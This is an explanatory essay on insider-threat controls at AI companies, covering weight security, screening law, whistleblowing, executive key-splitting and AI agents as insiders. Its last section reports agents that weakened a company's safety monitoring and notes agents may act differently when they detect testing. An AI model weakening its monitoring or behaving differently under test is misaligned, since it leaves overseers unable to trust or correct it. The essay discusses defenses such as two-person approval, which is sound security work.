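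Both companies have been revising their policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized around risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review, with its notes on the ASL standards in an appendix. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, after one of its unreleased models breached another company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

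The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels from RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 (stopping amateurs) to SL5 (plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states). It recommended SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Outsiders can't easily tell how secure the companies are. In *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well behind. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants US labs to be able to reach SL5, associates SL3 with defense against insiders and organized cybercriminals. If she was right, most labs did not yet have a solid defense against their own staff. Researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops. Her estimate is informal and a year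 and a half old, and the companies have probably improved since.

### Powers that a private employer lacks

A company can't copy the personnel reliability program, because much of it depends on powers that only a government has. Staff who handle nuclear weapons hold security clearances and let their superiors see their medical files. In the United States, disability law allows private employers to ask current staff about their health only when the question is job-related and the business needs the answer. Another federal law stops most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs. Thiergart thinks the government's clearance system would be too slow for AI companies even if they could use it.

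Criminal law is also of limited help. Prosecutors can charge people who steal trade secrets, but the more serious charge of economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would help a foreign government. Ding's case shows how hard this is to prove.

This objection is strong against screening but much weaker against the two-person rule, because a company needs no legal powers to make its own servers block the copying of weights until a second person approves it. A company can also keep the number of people with access very small, as the Department of Defense does with nuclear posts. Losing medical monitoring probably matters least, since when very few staff are dangerous, a check that wrongly flags even a few percent of harmless people produces mostly false alarms.

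### Foreign staff and the flow of ideas

The defendants in all three cases are foreign nationals, but three cases are too few to show that AI companies should trust foreigners less. The pattern could also arise because AI companies employ many foreigners and investigators may look harder at them. If a company has 1,000 foreign staff and three of them are thieves, a manager who treats nationality as a warning sign would be wrong about the other 997 and would still miss every American thief.

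Suspicion of non-citizens can also easily become suspicion of an ethnic group. Thiergart, who wants to welcome anyone willing to join "Team USA", illustrates the high share of non-citizens in technical jobs by guessing that about 70% of xAI's technical staff are East Asian. But many East Asian engineers are American citizens. The Justice Department started its China Initiative against economic espionage in 2018 and ended it in 2022, after critics said it had fed bias against people of Chinese descent. People can also make the opposite mistake. Before the Fort Hood shooting, some officers held back from disciplining the future shooter because they feared looking prejudiced.

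The best response is to base controls on roles and actions. If everyone who can copy model weights needs a second person's approval to do so, the company doesn't have to guess who is disloyal, and a foreign researcher follows the same rule as the chief scientist.

Openness is a harder problem. Thiergart argues that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs, in which people know only what their own work requires, would hurt productivity too much at AI companies. The argument is convincing for research ideas but much less so for model weights, because most researchers can use a model and discuss how it works without having a copy of the weights. Ideas also leave legally when people change jobs, and AI researchers have far more rival employers to talk to than warhead technicians do. When dismissing xAI's suit against OpenAI, the judge remarked that employers routinely ask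 candidates about their past work, and that treating such questions as theft could expose any employer to liability.

### Leaks and warnings

In a company's logs, an employee collecting documents to show that the company is hiding a danger looks much like one stealing secrets for a competitor, so strict monitoring will frighten both.

US law protects some whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, under which xAI sued Li, gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish staff for warning the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This protection doesn't extend to talking to journalists, and it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk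 of serious safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on more general laws. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

It is too early to know how well this works. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, claiming it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. As of that report, no court had ruled on the claim.

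Companies can reduce the conflict by keeping leak investigators away from the reporting channel. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* mentions that employees can anonymously report breaches of the company's safety policy to the officer in charge of it. That is useful, but the officer works for Anthropic, so a worried employee also needs someone outside the company to contact. Security depends on employees being able to report concerns safely, because staff who have seen a colleague punished for criticizing the company will probably not report a colleague who is behaving strangely.

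### Executives

The people who write a company's security rules can also waive them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Anthropic narrowed its promise about insiders roughly a week before it first had to keep that promise. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't need any outsider's approval.

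Nuclear practice is little help here. The President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the two-person rule applies only to the people who handle the weapons or carry out the order.

AI companies could do better than this by splitting a key among several people. Suppose unlocking the weights for copying takes any four of five shares, with three held by executives and two by outsiders, such as a board member and an independent assessor. The executives can't unlock the weights without at least one outsider, and the outsiders can't do it alone. A chief executive could still order engineers to build a new system without the lock, but that would take time and involve many people, some of whom might object.

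### AI agents as insiders

AI companies now use AI agents to write code and run experiments, with permissions much like an employee's. Thiergart argues that companies should treat these agents as a new kind of insider threat. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

Much of the reliability program, such as checking debts and medical history, doesn't apply to software. Testing before certification still does, and in one respect it is easier than with people, because a company can put copies of the same agent through thousands of situations. However, an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Continuous evaluation is also easier, since a company can record everything an agent does without invading anyone's privacy, but the agent must not have permission to change the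 recording.

The two-person rule needs more care with AI models, because two copies of the same model aren't independent. Suppose one model in 1,000 would sabotage its company if it could. Two unrelated models would both be saboteurs in about one pair in a million, but two copies of the same model would both be saboteurs in about one pair in 1,000, which is no better than letting one work alone. The second approver should therefore be a person or a very different model. A person can't read everything that a fast agent does, so human approval has to be limited to a short list of actions, such as copying weights or changing the monitoring system.

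Suspension might work better for AI agents than it has for people. Colleagues hesitate to report a pilot because a wrongful suspension would take away work he trained for. Wrongly suspending an agent only delays some of the company's work, so the company can act on much weaker evidence.
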